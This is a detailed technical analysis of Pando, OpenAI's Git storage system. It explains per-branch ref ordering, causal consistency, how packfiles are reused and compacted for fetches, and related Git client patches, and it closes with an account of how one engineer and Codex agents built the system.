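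GitHub is now moving away from the single order of updates. *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure* (White and Dye, 2026) describes a plan for replicas to agree on each ref separately. *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) presents a system built to let thousands of agents push to one repository at once.

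## How Pando accepts pushes to many branches at once

Pando orders the updates to each branch separately instead of putting all of a repository's pushes in one order, so two pushes compete only if they target the same branch. In exchange, OpenNET reports, OpenAI gave up the guarantee that a reader sees every branch as it stood at the same instant. Pando offers a weaker guarantee, causal consistency.

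### What causal consistency guarantees

Under causal consistency, anyone who sees an update also sees every update it depends on. In the standard definition, update y depends on update x if the same client made x and then y, or if the client that made y had already read the result of x. If z depends on y and y depends on x, then z also depends on x. Two updates are concurrent if neither depends on the other, and different readers may see concurrent updates in different orders.

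Git's first rule for replicas, that a server may show a new value for a ref only once it has every object reachable from it, is a guarantee of this kind. Let S be the set of stored objects that readers can find, and suppose that S already contains everything reachable from every published commit. A client now pushes a new commit n in a packfile P. It leaves out only objects reachable from commits h₁, h₂ and so on that the server has advertised, so

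R(n) ⊆ P ∪ R(h₁) ∪ R(h₂) ∪ …

The server had already published the h commits, so S contains everything reachable from them. Once S also contains the objects in P, nothing reachable from n is missing, and the server can safely publish n. In the earlier example of pushing C2, P contains C2, T2 and B2, and the only h is C1. This reasoning holds regardless of the order of pushes to other branches, so Pando doesn't need that order.

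This works only if the client has sent everything the server lacks, so the server has to check for gaps. It also requires that S never lose an object that a published commit needs.

Causal consistency is not enough to enforce the other rule, that only one of two competing pushes to a branch may succeed. The pushes of C2 and C3 don't depend on each other, so a system with only causal consistency could accept both, on different servers. Pando therefore also needs all servers to agree on a single sequence of values for each branch. According to Nesbitt, it records each branch update as a new version of that ref.

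### The path of a push

A push involves Pando's servers, which communicate with Git clients, and two kinds of storage. Cloud object storage holds the packfiles. A separate distributed database holds the metadata, which consists of the refs and a record of which commits and objects each stored packfile contains. Without this metadata, Pando couldn't tell which packfile contains C1 or which commit `main` points to.

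Nesbitt and OpenNET describe these parts, and Git's first rule largely determines the order in which a push has to use them. For the push of C2:

1. The client sends a request to move `main` from C1 to C2, followed by the packfile.
2. The server saves the packfile in cloud object storage exactly as it arrived. Pando never edits it afterwards.
3. The server records in the metadata database that this packfile contains C2, T2 and B2.
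4. The server asks the database to move `main` to C2 on condition that it still points to C1. If it does, the database records the new version.
5. The server tells the client that the push succeeded.

Cursor's Continuity also uploads each packfile to cloud object storage before publishing the push. But at step 4, Continuity updates one index file for the whole repository, while Pando updates an entry for `main` alone. In Pando, a push to another branch updates a different entry, so the push to `main` doesn't make it fail or wait.

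OpenNET reports that branches update independently "without locks", but Pando still needs coordination. A database that can survive the loss of a machine keeps several copies of each entry, and those copies have to agree on whether `main` has moved. Pando leaves this coordination to the database and limits it to a very small piece of data, a ref's name and a commit ID. Because the database is distributed, it can also keep the entries for different branches on different machines.

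The database somewhat resembles the one in Pearce's failed experiment at Google, which also recorded the location of every object. Pushing C2 adds only three object records to the database, however large the repository is, and the objects themselves stay packed. Pearce's experiment had trouble with clones, which needed millions of lookups.

If Pando carries out the steps in this order, a crash can leave unused data behind but can't leave a branch pointing to missing objects.

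| When the server crashes | What remains | What the developer finds |
|---|---|---|
| During the upload | At most an unused file | The push failed, and `main` is still at C1 |
| After the upload | A packfile that the database doesn't list | The same |
| After step 3 | Listed objects that no ref leads to | The same |
| After step 4 | A finished push | The connection broke, but `main` is at C2 |

In the first three cases, the developer pushes again. In the last, `main` has already moved to C2, so if the developer pushes again, the Git client reports that everything is up to date. If a colleague has since moved `main` past C2, the client refuses to push, and the developer finds C2 in the history after the next fetch. Similarly, a server that loses contact with the database during step 4 can't determine whether the update went through, so it has to read the branch's recent versions before it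 answers.

Leftover packfiles take up space and eventually have to be deleted, which is the riskier part. If a cleanup program checks C2's packfile after step 3, when no ref leads to it, and deletes it just as step 4 moves `main`, the branch will point to a commit that no longer exists. Ordinary Git reduces this risk by waiting two weeks, by default, before it deletes unreachable objects. The same precaution would work for Pando, since a push takes seconds. Failures that depend on exact timing are hard to find with ordinary tests, and OpenNET reports that OpenAI also used formal verification.

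### Different branches and the same branch

Suppose two agents start from the same commit on trunk. One pushes commit A1 to a new branch A, and the other pushes B1 to a new branch B. Each upload takes 300 milliseconds and each ref update takes 50. If all ref updates in the repository must follow a single order, the uploads can overlap but the ref updates can't, so one push takes 350 milliseconds and the other 400. In Pando, the ref updates can overlap too, so both pushes take 350 milliseconds.

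With two agents the difference hardly matters, but it grows with their number. If n₁ pushes go to the first branch, n₂ to the second and so on, and each ref update takes T, the updates take

T × (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_k) in a single order,

T × max(n₁, n₂, …, n_k) in a separate order for each branch.

If 1,000 pushes go to separate branches, the 50 seconds calculated earlier falls to 50 milliseconds. No real system will reach this lower limit, because the servers and the database would have to process all the pushes at once. If all 1,000 pushes go to one branch, both formulas give 50 seconds. Ordering each branch's updates separately also limits the effects of a fault. If the update to branch A hangs for ten seconds, the agent working on B doesn't have to wait.

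The second agent may have built its work on A1, after either fetching it from Pando or copying it from the first agent's disk. In both cases, the Git client includes A1 in the packfile for B, because Pando advertises only trunk to a client that is creating a branch, according to Nesbitt. The packfile then depends on trunk and no other branch, so the push to B doesn't have to wait for the push to A.

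Suppose branch A is at commit A1, and the agents push commits A2 and A3 to it, each with A1 as its parent. Pando can store both packfiles and list their contents at the same time, but the database accepts only the first ref update to reach it, in this case the one to A2.

If the second agent then combines the two changes in a merge commit, A4, its client uploads A3 again along with A4. Pando already has A3 from the refused push, but the client can't detect this because no ref leads to A3. A refused push therefore leads to a second upload and wastes some storage as well as the agent's time.

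### What readers lose

Suppose one push moves branch A from A0 to A1, and another moves branch B from B0 to B1 one second later. If updates to all branches shared a single order, a reader could see neither change, only the change to A, or both. In Pando, a reader may also see A0 together with B1. The repository was never in that state, because A had already moved when B did.

A server could show the update to B but not the one to A in at least two ways. It might look up refs one by one, reading A just before ten o'clock and B two seconds later. Or it might read from a copy of the database that has received the update to B but not yet the one to A. If k branches each change once, readers can see k + 1 combinations of old and new values when all the changes follow a single order, and up to 2^k when each branch is ordered independently. For ten branches, that is 11 combinations versus 1,024.

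In any of these views, a client can download each commit it sees with its full history. According to Git's documentation, someone reading from Git while a transaction changes several refs may also see only some of the changes. This period is usually very short on a single disk but could last longer between servers.

An out-of-date view of a single branch would be more serious, because a developer might be unable to fetch a commit they had just pushed. The standard definition of causal consistency rules this out, since the same client made both requests, but the push and the fetch use separate connections, so the system has to identify them as coming from the same client. CI jobs are harder to protect because the CI system typically specifies which commit to test, so nothing in the repository's records connects the job's fetch with the push. Pando can protect such a job only by looking up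 the branch's latest version or by finding the commit directly through its ID.

*OpenAI Pando* describes the guarantee as consistency for each branch, which suggests that Pando returns the latest value when a client asks for one branch. This reading is also more plausible because OpenAI runs all its monorepo development on Pando. With many CI jobs for each push, even rare failures to find a commit would soon become a nuisance.

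Most developers and agents work on one branch and compare it with trunk, so they lose very little. If their view of trunk is a second old, they are in the same position as someone who fetched a second earlier. The people who could be harmed are those whose tools assume that several branches belong together:

- A backup program that copies every branch may save a combination that never existed. The next run normally corrects it, but someone who restores that particular backup gets the mismatch.
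- A developer may split a large change into a stack of branches, each built on the one before. After the developer rewrites the whole stack, a reviewer may see the new version of the second branch with the old version of the first, and so a misleading list of changes.
- A deployment program that takes code from one branch and settings from another could combine new settings with old code. This is the most dangerous of the three because it can affect a running service.

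In a monorepo, a team can easily avoid the last problem by committing the code and the settings together. Each commit records the whole project, so the team gets both or neither.

Two agents that use branches to divide up work may both start the same task. Suppose each claims the task by creating its own branch, then checks whether the other has done the same. If every read returned the latest value, at least one agent would see the other's branch. Under causal consistency, each can miss the other's branch because neither claim depends on the other. The agents can prevent this by trying to create the *same* branch, such as `claims/task-17`, because Pando will accept only one of the two pushes. OpenNET reports that OpenAI plans to use Pando to coordinate large groups of agents that change shared code in real time, so preventing duplicate claims could become more important.

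### Pushes that move several refs

An ordinary push of several branches fits this design well, because Pando can accept one update and refuse another.

An atomic push, which must move all its refs or none, is harder to support. A release script might use one to move a release branch and create the matching tag. If Pando updated the two refs separately, the first update might succeed and the second fail. If the database supports transactions across several entries, Pando could check all the old values and move all the refs in one transaction. Only other pushes to those refs would have to wait. OpenAI could also have left out support for atomic pushes, in which case the Git client would report an error and change nothing. Neither Nesbitt nor OpenNET says which OpenAI chose.

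Even a transaction would solve the problem only for the writer, because a reader who looks up the branch before the transaction and the tag after it will still see the new tag but the old branch. The release script is safe, but a program that waits for the new tag and then builds the commit it last saw on the release branch could build the wrong version. It should build the commit that the tag points to.

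### The test with 1,000 clients

OpenAI compared Pando with its own models of three-phase commit and a write-ahead log. In the test, 1,000 clients each pushed a separate commit.

| Design | Time for all 1,000 pushes | Pushes per second | Total time divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pando | 7.71 s | 130 | 7.7 ms |
| Three-phase commit | 56.52 s | 18 | 57 ms |
| Write-ahead log | 96.26 s | 10 | 96 ms |

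Pando finished about 7 times as fast as three-phase commit and 12 times as fast as the log. If all clients started together and finished at an even rate, the average wait was about 4 seconds with Pando, 28 with three-phase commit and 48 with the log. The difference would add up for an agent that pushes after every round of corrections.

The clients almost certainly pushed to separate branches, because 1,000 separate commits with the same parent could not all have succeeded on one branch. Separate branches are the best case for Pando, and the slower results are expected from designs that put all pushes in a single order. The test is therefore good evidence that removing the single order helps with a burst of pushes to unrelated branches, which is the load that coding agents create.

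OpenAI's test is weaker evidence that Pando is faster than the best rival systems, because OpenAI built its own models of those systems and the results depend on choices such as the number of replicas, the distance between them and the amount of batching. The log's throughput looks especially low. It took 96 milliseconds per push, about what a log would take if it made a separate write to cloud object storage for each push. Cursor avoids this by batching pushes, and it reports limits more than ten times as high. If larger writes took no longer, batches of ten would cut the log's time in OpenAI's test to about 10 seconds, close to Pando's.

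Cursor's figures show that a system can put a repository's pushes in a single order and still accept more than 10 a second. They don't show that Continuity would beat Pando, because they come from different machines and repositories and describe a sustained rate instead of a single burst. Pando's clearer advantage is that its limit should rise as OpenAI adds machines, whereas all of Continuity's writes for a repository normally go through one server. Confirming this would take a series of tests with more clients and more machines, because a single test with 1,000 clients can't show how the limit changes. Entirely independent pushes would all finish in about the time of one, so something other than branch order probably limited Pando in the 7.71-second test, possibly the database, the servers or the machines running the clients.

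The result has very little bearing on pushes to trunk. If the same 1,000 clients had all pushed to trunk from the same commit, one would have succeeded and 999 would have failed, as on any other Git server. If the clients that failed then combined their changes with the new trunk and pushed again at the same time, and repeated this until every client had succeeded, delivering the 1,000 commits would take 500,500 pushes in total.

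Pando accepted 130 pushes a second in the test, but those pushes overlapped. Updates to trunk have to follow one another, so the test doesn't show that Pando can update trunk that fast. If a merge queue needed 100 milliseconds to read trunk's latest commit and move the branch, it could make 10 merges a second, or 864,000 a day. That is far more than the 30,000 or so merges a day at Anthropic, so automatic tests would probably hold up merges long before the ref update did.

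Pando can still speed up merges indirectly, because they no longer wait behind pushes to other branches. In the hypothetical company with 500 open changes, merges make up 500 of 2,500 daily updates, or one in five. Suppose a burst brings 19 updates a second in that proportion, the rate at which the average wait in a single queue was 475 milliseconds. If trunk has its own queue, only 3.8 updates a second join it, and the same queueing formula gives an average wait of about 6 milliseconds per merge.

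## How Pando serves fetches and clones

According to *OpenAI Pando*, Pando sends clients the packfiles it received in earlier pushes instead of building a new one for each client. This removes most of the computation from a fetch, but clients may download objects they already have. The approach works only if Pando controls what each pushed packfile depends on.

### The work behind an ordinary fetch

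To serve a client that has C1 and wants C2, an ordinary Git server has to find the objects in R(C2) − R(C1) and pack them. Git's progress messages show these steps. During "Counting objects", the server walks from the requested commits through their parents, directories and files, and lists the objects the client lacks. During "Compressing objects", it searches for similar objects that it can store as deltas. It then writes the packfile and sends it.

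In 2025 Scott Chacon timed a clone of a repository with 3 million objects. It took 2 minutes and 36 seconds. Downloading the 1.3 gigabytes at 24 MiB per second accounts for less than a minute of that. The rest was spent on the server preparing the data and the client processing it.

Git servers have shortcuts for both steps. They copy existing deltas from stored packfiles where they can, which saves searching for new ones. For the counting, GitHub's *Counting Objects* (2015) describes bitmap indexes, a method that databases have used since the 1970s. For selected commits, the server stores a row of bits, one for each object, with a 1 if the object is reachable from that commit. With the seven objects of the earlier example in the order C1, C2, T1, T2, T3, B1, B2, the rows are

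R(C2) = 1111111

R(C1) = 1010110

The client needs the objects with a 1 in the first row and a 0 in the second, which are C2, T2 and B2. Even for 3 million objects, a row takes up at most 375 kilobytes, and a processor can compare two rows almost instantly.

Bitmaps help least with the newest commits, and CI jobs mostly fetch commits that are a few minutes old. The server computes bitmaps when it repacks the repository, so for anything pushed since then it has to walk the history until it reaches a commit that has one. Once the server has listed the objects a client needs, it still has to build a packfile for that client.

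Datadog's engineers rejected an ordinary download cache because such a cache normally identifies a file by its address, while all fetches from a repository use the same address and carry their "want" and "have" lines in the body of the request. *GNOME GitLab Git traffic caching* (2026), a post about the GNOME desktop project's servers, notes that traditional caches ignore the body, and describes a cache that reads it and shares one reply among identical fetches. This suits fresh clones, which send no "have" lines. A fetch that updates an existing copy matches another only if both clients want the same commits and list the same commits as already present.

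### Sending packfiles as they arrived

OpenNET reports that Pando keeps each pushed packfile unchanged in shared cloud storage and serves it to other clients directly from a cache. To answer a fetch, Pando therefore chooses which packfiles to send, using a database that records the commits and objects in each one. If a client has C1 and wants C2, the packfile from the push of C2 contains exactly the three missing objects, so Pando can send it as it is.

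A client that is further behind needs several packfiles, but an ordinary fetch reply can carry only one. A server can join them into one by writing a header with the total number of objects, copying the compressed objects from each file without unpacking them, and adding a new checksum at the end. The deltas still work because each one identifies its base by ID or by how far back the base lies in the same packfile. Joining takes some processor time, though far less than searching for deltas.

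Suppose an agent pushes a commit and 1,000 CI jobs fetch it. Each job's machine has an older copy of trunk, and the copies stop at 40 different commits. In this invented example, building a packfile takes half a second of processor time, choosing stored packfiles takes 5 milliseconds, and a job lacks 20 megabytes on average. Pando's stored packfiles don't exactly match what each job lacks, so Pando sends 30 megabytes.

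| | Ordinary server | Ordinary server that caches replies | Pando |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packfiles built | 1,000 | 40 | 0 |
| Processor time | 500 s | 20 s | 5 s |
| Data sent | 20 GB | 20 GB | 30 GB |

This burst would keep an ordinary 16-processor server fully busy for about 31 seconds. Caching replies removes nearly all of that work, so for this burst Pando's design is only a small improvement on a good cache, and Pando sends 50% more data.

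The difference is larger when requests vary. If the 1,000 clients had 1,000 different starting points, a cache of replies would save nothing. Such a cache also works poorly for clones of a busy repository. In the invented company with 500 merges a day, trunk changes about once a minute during working hours. A clone that starts after a merge requests a different commit, so the cached reply no longer matches and the server has to prepare another 10 gigabytes. Pando can instead send the same large packfiles as before, plus a small one for the merge. Pando never edits a stored packfile, so a cached copy can't go out of date.

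Reusing packfiles may also have made pushes faster. InfoQ's *OpenAI Scales Git for Coding Agents with Pando* (2026) attributes the fall in push times partly to this reuse. That is plausible if fetches and pushes shared processors on the old servers, because pushes would then have had to wait while the servers built packfiles for fetches.

### Why Pando advertises only trunk

A packfile is of little use to other clients if it depends on objects that few of them have. According to OpenNET, Pando prevents this by advertising only trunk during a push, which makes the dependencies predictable.

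To see what could go wrong otherwise, suppose trunk is at C2. Ann pushes a private branch with one commit, P1, which contains a new root tree, T4, and a new version of `parser.py`, B3. Ben fetches Ann's branch, adds a commit, Q1, with root tree T5 and another version of the file, B4, and pushes his work to a new branch.

If the server advertises every branch, Ben's client can infer that the server has P1 and everything reachable from it, so it packs only Q1, T5 and B4. It probably encodes B4 as a delta against Ann's B3. Suppose a CI job that has trunk but has never fetched Ann's branch requests Q1 and receives Ben's packfile as he pushed it. The job's machine lacks both B3, which it needs to rebuild B4, and Q1's parent. The Git client checks for missing objects before it accepts new history, so the fetch fails.

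If Pando sent Ann's packfile along with Ben's, a job testing one small change might have to download a long chain of unrelated work, because Ann may have built on a third person's branch, and that person on a fourth's. Pando would also have to keep Ann's packfile for as long as Ben's depended on it, even if she deleted her branch.

If Pando advertises only trunk, Ben's client has to include Ann's objects in its packfile, which then contains Q1, T5, B4, P1, T4 and B3. A client whose copy of trunk includes C2 needs only this packfile. If a client has an older copy, Pando also sends the packfiles that bring trunk up to C2. Neither client needs the packfile from Ann's push.

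The drawback is that Ben uploads Ann's objects again and Pando stores them twice. If ten agents each build on a two-megabyte change of Ann's, they upload 20 extra megabytes. That is little compared with the data a thousand CI jobs download when they fetch a chain of branches, but the extra uploads and storage grow when agents build heavily on each other's unmerged work.

To push to a branch that already exists, the client has to learn the branch's current tip, because the push request states the branch's old value. The client normally takes this value from the advertisement. OpenNET states the trunk-only rule for pushes in general but does not describe how Pando handles this case. If Pando also advertises the branch's own tip for later pushes, the second packfile may depend on the first. This is manageable because anyone fetching the branch needs both packfiles anyway.

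Trunk also changes so quickly that a developer who last fetched an hour ago doesn't have its latest commit. A client can use an advertised commit to leave objects out of a push only if it has that commit itself. If the server advertises only trunk's latest commit, an ordinary client can't tell what the server already has and may pack the entire history. Git offers two ways to avoid this. The server can advertise more commit IDs without attaching them to branches, which would let Pando list older points on trunk. Or the client can turn on `push.negotiate`, which makes it look for shared commits before a push, much as it does in a fetch. Pando must use one of these or something equivalent, because otherwise small pushes would often become enormous.

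### What clients download twice

A stored packfile rarely contains exactly the objects a client needs. For example, a reviewer who already has Ann's branch and fetches Ben's receives Ann's objects again. The client has to download and check these duplicates, and they take up disk space until it cleans up. They do no other harm, because Git identifies objects by their content.

Larger packfiles make the overlap worse. Suppose one packfile covers 100 pushes and contains 50 megabytes, and a client lacks only the last 20 pushes, or about 10 megabytes. If Pando sends the whole file, 40 megabytes are wasted. If a download includes D unneeded megabytes, the connection carries b megabits per second, and reuse saves t seconds on the server, the client still gets its data sooner when

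8D / b < t.

If Pando sends 40 unneeded megabytes but saves half a second of waiting, the fetch finishes sooner only on a connection faster than 640 megabits per second. Machines in a data centre usually have that, but a laptop at home may not. At 50 megabits per second, the extra data takes 6.4 seconds. But if the old server was so overloaded that fetches waited ten seconds for a packfile, any connection above 32 megabits per second is fast enough. Sending the extra data therefore suits OpenAI's traffic, much of which comes from automated jobs on fast networks, better than it would suit a public host with users all over the world. Some of the petabyte that Pando sends each day is probably data the clients already had.

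Sending whole packfiles also means that a client can receive objects it didn't ask for, which ordinary Git servers prevent. Suppose an agent pushes a commit containing a password, then removes the password and replaces the branch. An ordinary clone would no longer include the old commit, but if that commit shares a packfile with objects that clients still need, Pando might keep sending it until a cleanup removes it. Inside a company where everyone can read the whole monorepo, the extra objects are mostly harmless. A host that serves many customers would need to keep packfiles with different readers strictly separate, which could matter if OpenAI offers Pando's technology to others, as OpenNET reports it is considering.

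### Merging small packfiles

Pando merges packfiles in the background, a process called compaction, because a year of pushes would otherwise leave it with millions of tiny ones. OpenNET compares the method to a log-structured merge tree.

A log-structured merge tree, or LSM tree, is a way of storing data for databases that receive many writes. The database writes new records to small files instead of inserting them into existing large ones. When enough small files accumulate, it merges them into a medium-sized file, and it later merges medium-sized files into large ones, and so on. Writes stay fast because each one only adds a small file. A reader may have to look in several files, but merging keeps the number of files low.

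Suppose Pando receives 1,000 packfiles of one megabyte each and merges them ten at a time. For simplicity, this example ignores any space that merging saves.

| Step | Packfiles before | Packfiles after | Data rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| First merges | 1,000 of 1 MB | 100 of 10 MB | 1 GB |
| Second merges | 100 of 10 MB | 10 of 100 MB | 1 GB |
| Third merge | 10 of 100 MB | 1 of 1 GB | 1 GB |

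Each byte goes through at most three merges, so Pando rewrites 3 gigabytes in total. In general, merging f packfiles at a time reduces N packfiles to one in log N / log f rounds. Pando merges packfiles as pushes arrive, so the number of files stays small. After 999 pushes there are nine packfiles of each size, 27 in total, and the next push triggers all three rounds.

The number of files per merge determines how much rewriting Pando does and how many files it leaves for readers.

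| Policy for the same 1,000 pushes | Data rewritten | Most packfiles between merges |
|---|---|---|
| Never merge | 0 | 1,000 |
| Merge ten at a time | 3 GB | 27 |
| Merge two at a time | 8.1 GB | 9 |
| Merge everything after each push | about 500 GB | 1 |

GitHub used to keep its repositories close to the state in the last row. It didn't repack after every push, but its maintenance jobs repacked the whole repository into a single packfile. GitHub's *Scaling monorepo maintenance* (2021) explains that these full repacks took a lot of computing resources, and that failed jobs on the largest repositories caused slowdowns that were hard to fix. Git now offers geometric repacking, which merges small packfiles and leaves a large one alone until enough new data has built up beside it. Geometric repacking resembles an LSM tree, so Pando's compaction applies a well-tested idea to files in cloud storage.

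Merging packfiles also improves compression, according to OpenNET. When 100 pushes each change the same file, one push's packfile can't store its version as a delta against another push's version unless that other version was on trunk. Once all 100 versions are in the same packfile, Pando can store most of them as small deltas against neighbouring versions. It can also keep a single copy of the objects that Ann and Ben both uploaded.

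Searching for deltas takes a lot of processor time. Pando does this work during compaction instead of during a fetch, so it can schedule the search and run it once for all later readers. If compacting 100 pushes takes 30 seconds and 1,000 jobs download the result, the work averages 0.03 seconds per job. Compacting a branch that only two jobs read before an agent deletes it would be a waste.

When Pando merges packfiles, it makes sense to combine trunk's packfiles with each other and leave out most short-lived branches. If Pando merged trunk's history with unfinished branches, every new clone would download those branches too, which would undo some of the benefit of advertising only trunk.

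Compaction replaces the original packfiles with a merged one, so if the program drops an object and Pando then deletes the originals, that object is lost. Rubicon, GitHub's new storage system, also compacts packfiles on separate machines, and Nesbitt reports that each machine checks that the new files contain exactly the same objects before publishing them. Deleting the old files too early can also break a fetch already under way. In ordinary Git before version 2.56, a program with an out-of-date list of packfiles could report that an object was missing because a repack had deleted the packfile it was listed under, even though another copy existed. Pando has to keep the old packfiles available at least until the downloads that use them have finished.

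### The wait for the first byte

Time to first byte is the delay between a client's request and the arrival of the first data. This delay can be most of the total time for a small fetch, and an agent that fetches dozens of times an hour waits through it every time.

An ordinary Git server has to finish counting objects before it can send the first byte of a packfile, because the packfile's header includes the object count. A faster network doesn't shorten this delay. The progress messages that developers see before then are sent separately. Pando already has the object count of every stored packfile, so it can start sending as soon as it has chosen the files.

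OpenAI's post discusses compaction and time to first byte under one heading, but the two goals conflict. CI jobs need a commit immediately after the push, when its packfile is still small and poorly compressed. Compacting the new data first would make every job wait, so it is better to send the original file immediately and merge it later. But if compaction has fallen behind, a client that hasn't fetched for a week may need hundreds of small files.

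If each read from cloud storage takes 30 milliseconds to begin, reading 1,000 packfiles one after another adds 30 seconds of waiting, however small they are. Reading 50 at a time reduces this to 0.6 seconds. With only 27 packfiles, Pando could request them all at once and wait 0.03 seconds. Caches help with popular files, but old packfiles from a quiet week may no longer be cached.

More frequent merging can also slow clients down. Each merge produces a new file that no cache has yet, so the next clients have to wait for cloud storage. The merged file also contains more data that a nearly up-to-date client doesn't need. Pando could limit both problems by keeping the small files for a while after merging them, though this would use more storage. A client that is a few minutes behind would then get the small files, and a new clone would get the large one.

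### Packfile URIs and parallel downloads

Pando works with unmodified Git clients, but OpenAI has also changed the client to make better use of Pando. Blau's *index-pack*, an August 2026 draft change to OpenAI's public Git repository, shows that the company maintains a branch of Git named `codex` for internal use and builds the version that Codex runs from that branch. Codex agents can therefore use a change before the Git project accepts it.

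The most important change concerns packfile URIs, which let a server replace part of its reply with web addresses to download from. Git's design document *packfile uri* describes the exchange. The client first states which kinds of address it accepts, such as HTTPS. The server replies with a list of addresses and an ordinary packfile containing whatever the files at those addresses leave out. The client downloads and indexes everything before checking that no object is missing.

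That order suits pushed packfiles, which are incomplete without the history before them. *With big repos and slower connections, git clone can be hard* (Hamano, 2024) quotes Jeff King, a Git developer, who points out that a packfile URI carries no "connectivity guarantees", meaning that the file at the address doesn't have to be a complete piece of history. Clients that use packfile URIs must download the whole file, because requesting only part of it would need a change to the protocol. They can therefore still receive objects they already have.

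An ordinary server that uses packfile URIs still works out which objects the client needs before replacing some of them with addresses. Git's own server can replace only individual blobs that an operator has listed, and the design document marks the feature as experimental. Pando gains more because it already stores its history in packfiles and can give clients the addresses of those packfiles, so the data doesn't have to pass through its Git servers.

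Most Git users don't currently benefit from this. The feature requires version 2 of Git's protocol, and the client setting that lists acceptable kinds of address is empty by default. Steinhardt (2026), in *http*, a message to Git's mailing list, gives a security reason for leaving it empty: a server could otherwise direct clients to any location. Steinhardt suggests that turning the feature on by default would be more reasonable if clients accepted only addresses on the server's own host. That wouldn't help a server that keeps its packfiles on a separate storage service, unless it also made them available under its own hostname. The protocol also can't pass on login details for the downloads, so a company with private code needs another safeguard, such as temporary addresses that are hard to guess.

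Tan's 2019 proposal *CDN offloading of fetch response*, which introduced packfile URIs, already mentioned downloading several packfiles at once as a possible improvement. According to OpenNET, OpenAI has submitted an extension that lets clients download packfiles and their indexes in parallel. If each connection reaches 100 megabytes per second, a clone of ten one-gigabyte packfiles takes 100 seconds with one connection and 10 seconds with ten, provided the client's network can carry a gigabyte per second.

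Parallel downloads exposed faults in Git. If two fetches on the same machine downloaded the same packfile, both appended data to the same temporary file, which could duplicate pieces and corrupt the file. Ted Nyman, who co-wrote OpenAI's post, changed Git so that each download keeps its own position in the file. Since a packfile never changes, both downloads now write the same bytes in the same places. Nyman also fixed how Git resumes a fetch that was interrupted after it received the whole packfile but before it indexed it. When the client tries to resume the download, the server may return an error because there is nothing left to send. Git now accepts that reply and checks the file it already has.

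These fixes have gone further in review than OpenAI's other client changes. By August, Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano, had added the sign-off that marks patches taken into the project's own tree. Once released, the fixes will help anyone who has turned on packfile URIs, whatever server they use. The parallel extension is a larger change, and OpenNET reports only that OpenAI has submitted it.

### When the client is the bottleneck

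A client can't use a packfile until it has an index, and to make one it normally has to unpack and hash every object. Blau timed this on an 844-megabyte packfile made up mostly of complete files. Indexing took a median of 36 seconds, or about 190 megabits per second, so on a fast network the client would take far longer to process the data than to download it. Hashing took 72% of the processor time.

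Blau's draft lets other processor cores do the hashing while the main program keeps unpacking. With two extra workers, the median fell to 19 seconds. A packfile with many deltas showed no improvement, and Blau has since changed the queue that distributes the work but has not repeated the timings. The option is off by default, so it would help stock clients only after the project accepted it and users turned it on.

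Downloading ready-made indexes could save more, but the client must then either trust the server's index or hash the objects anyway to check it. A client can also index several packfiles in parallel. Thin packfiles limit this because the client must have the bases their deltas refer to before it can index them. Compaction can remove this limit by putting the bases and deltas in the same file.

Clients that receive many packfiles also have to merge them on their own disks. In partial clones, which fetch certain objects only when needed, Git's maintenance program can skip some packfiles, or rewrite all of them when merging the small ones would be enough. Two of Blau's changes in the `codex` branch prevent these problems. Both changes carry only Blau's sign-off.

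### Explicit haves and diagnostics

OpenNET describes "explicit haves" as a way to exclude more precisely the objects that a client already has. This addresses the main drawback of Pando's design, but ordinary fetches have a similar problem. In *fetch*, a set of patches to Git, Stolee (2026) explains that the exchange of "want" and "have" lines is supposed to find enough common history to keep the server from sending too many extra objects, but that this can fail.

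A machine used by coding agents could easily run into this. Suppose it has 400 recent commits on local branches that no agent has pushed. After the first match, the client may send "have" lines for those commits next and reach its limit of 256 unmatched lines. It might then never send the older trunk commit that it shares with the server, and so download history it already has. If the client could tell the server directly that it has that trunk commit, the server could leave the history out.

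Reusing packfiles can also give a client commits it didn't request. The CI job that fetched Ben's branch also received Ann's commit P1, possibly along with commits that no branch on the machine leads to. An ordinary client builds its "have" lines from its own refs, so it never lists those extra commits. If explicit haves cover them, Pando can skip packfiles whose contents the client already received this way.

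Stock clients don't send explicit haves. If the Git project accepts a change that only affects which ordinary "have" lines a client sends, stock clients could benefit with any host, but a new kind of message would need support on both sides. OpenNET lists explicit haves among the patches OpenAI has sent to the project, so review has begun, but this doesn't mean the project has agreed to the change. Stolee's patches, in their fourth version by May 2026, give users more control over which commits a client offers and could meet part of the same need.

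OpenAI has also submitted patches that help diagnose network problems and trace slow operations, according to OpenNET. A slow clone from Pando could have many causes, including a database lookup, a packfile missing from the cache, a poor connection or hashing on the client, and timings for each step would show which one to fix. The patches don't depend on Pando, so all Git users could benefit if the Git project accepts them. Git 2.56 already includes a similar measurement, the number of bytes Git writes to packfiles. OpenAI's `codex` branch contains a change named `pack-bytes`, which may be related.

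## How one engineer and Codex agents built and checked Pando

OpenAI took Pando from design to production in ten weeks. According to *OpenAI Pando*, one engineer designed it, a team of Codex agents implemented it, and live traffic began in April 2026. The design work therefore started between 21 January and 19 February. The ten weeks don't include moving the whole monorepo, unlike the five months Anthropic gives for its switch to Scion.

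### Who did what

The engineer was most likely Aaron Friel. OpenAI's post lists Friel first, ahead of Blau, which isn't alphabetical order, and Friel had done similar work before. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, December 2025) describes a demonstration in which Friel set out to rewrite Bazel Diff, a tool that decides what CI needs to build, with Codex. The new version was to be in Rust instead of Kotlin and fully compatible with the old one. Agents are well suited to such a job because they can run both versions on the same input and look for differences. They can check a new Git server the same way, by comparing its results with those of ordinary Git.

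OpenNET reports that agents wrote and tested most of Pando's code, so people may have done some of the work by hand. Neither account covers how much of the code a person read before Pando went live. Nicholson says OpenAI's approach keeps people accountable for every line that ships, but someone can be accountable for code without having read it all. In July, Every found that OpenAI's engineers were reviewing AI-written code, tests and fixes, so people probably read at least part of Pando's code.

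An automatic security scan also checks every pull request at OpenAI and blocks any it flags, according to 龙's article *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*, which covers a podcast interview with Tibo Sottiaux, the head of Codex. The interview came months after Pando's launch, so this check may be newer than Pando. Sottiaux advises engineers to agree on what a component should do and which conditions must always hold, and to worry less about the code inside it, an approach that suits systems written by agents.

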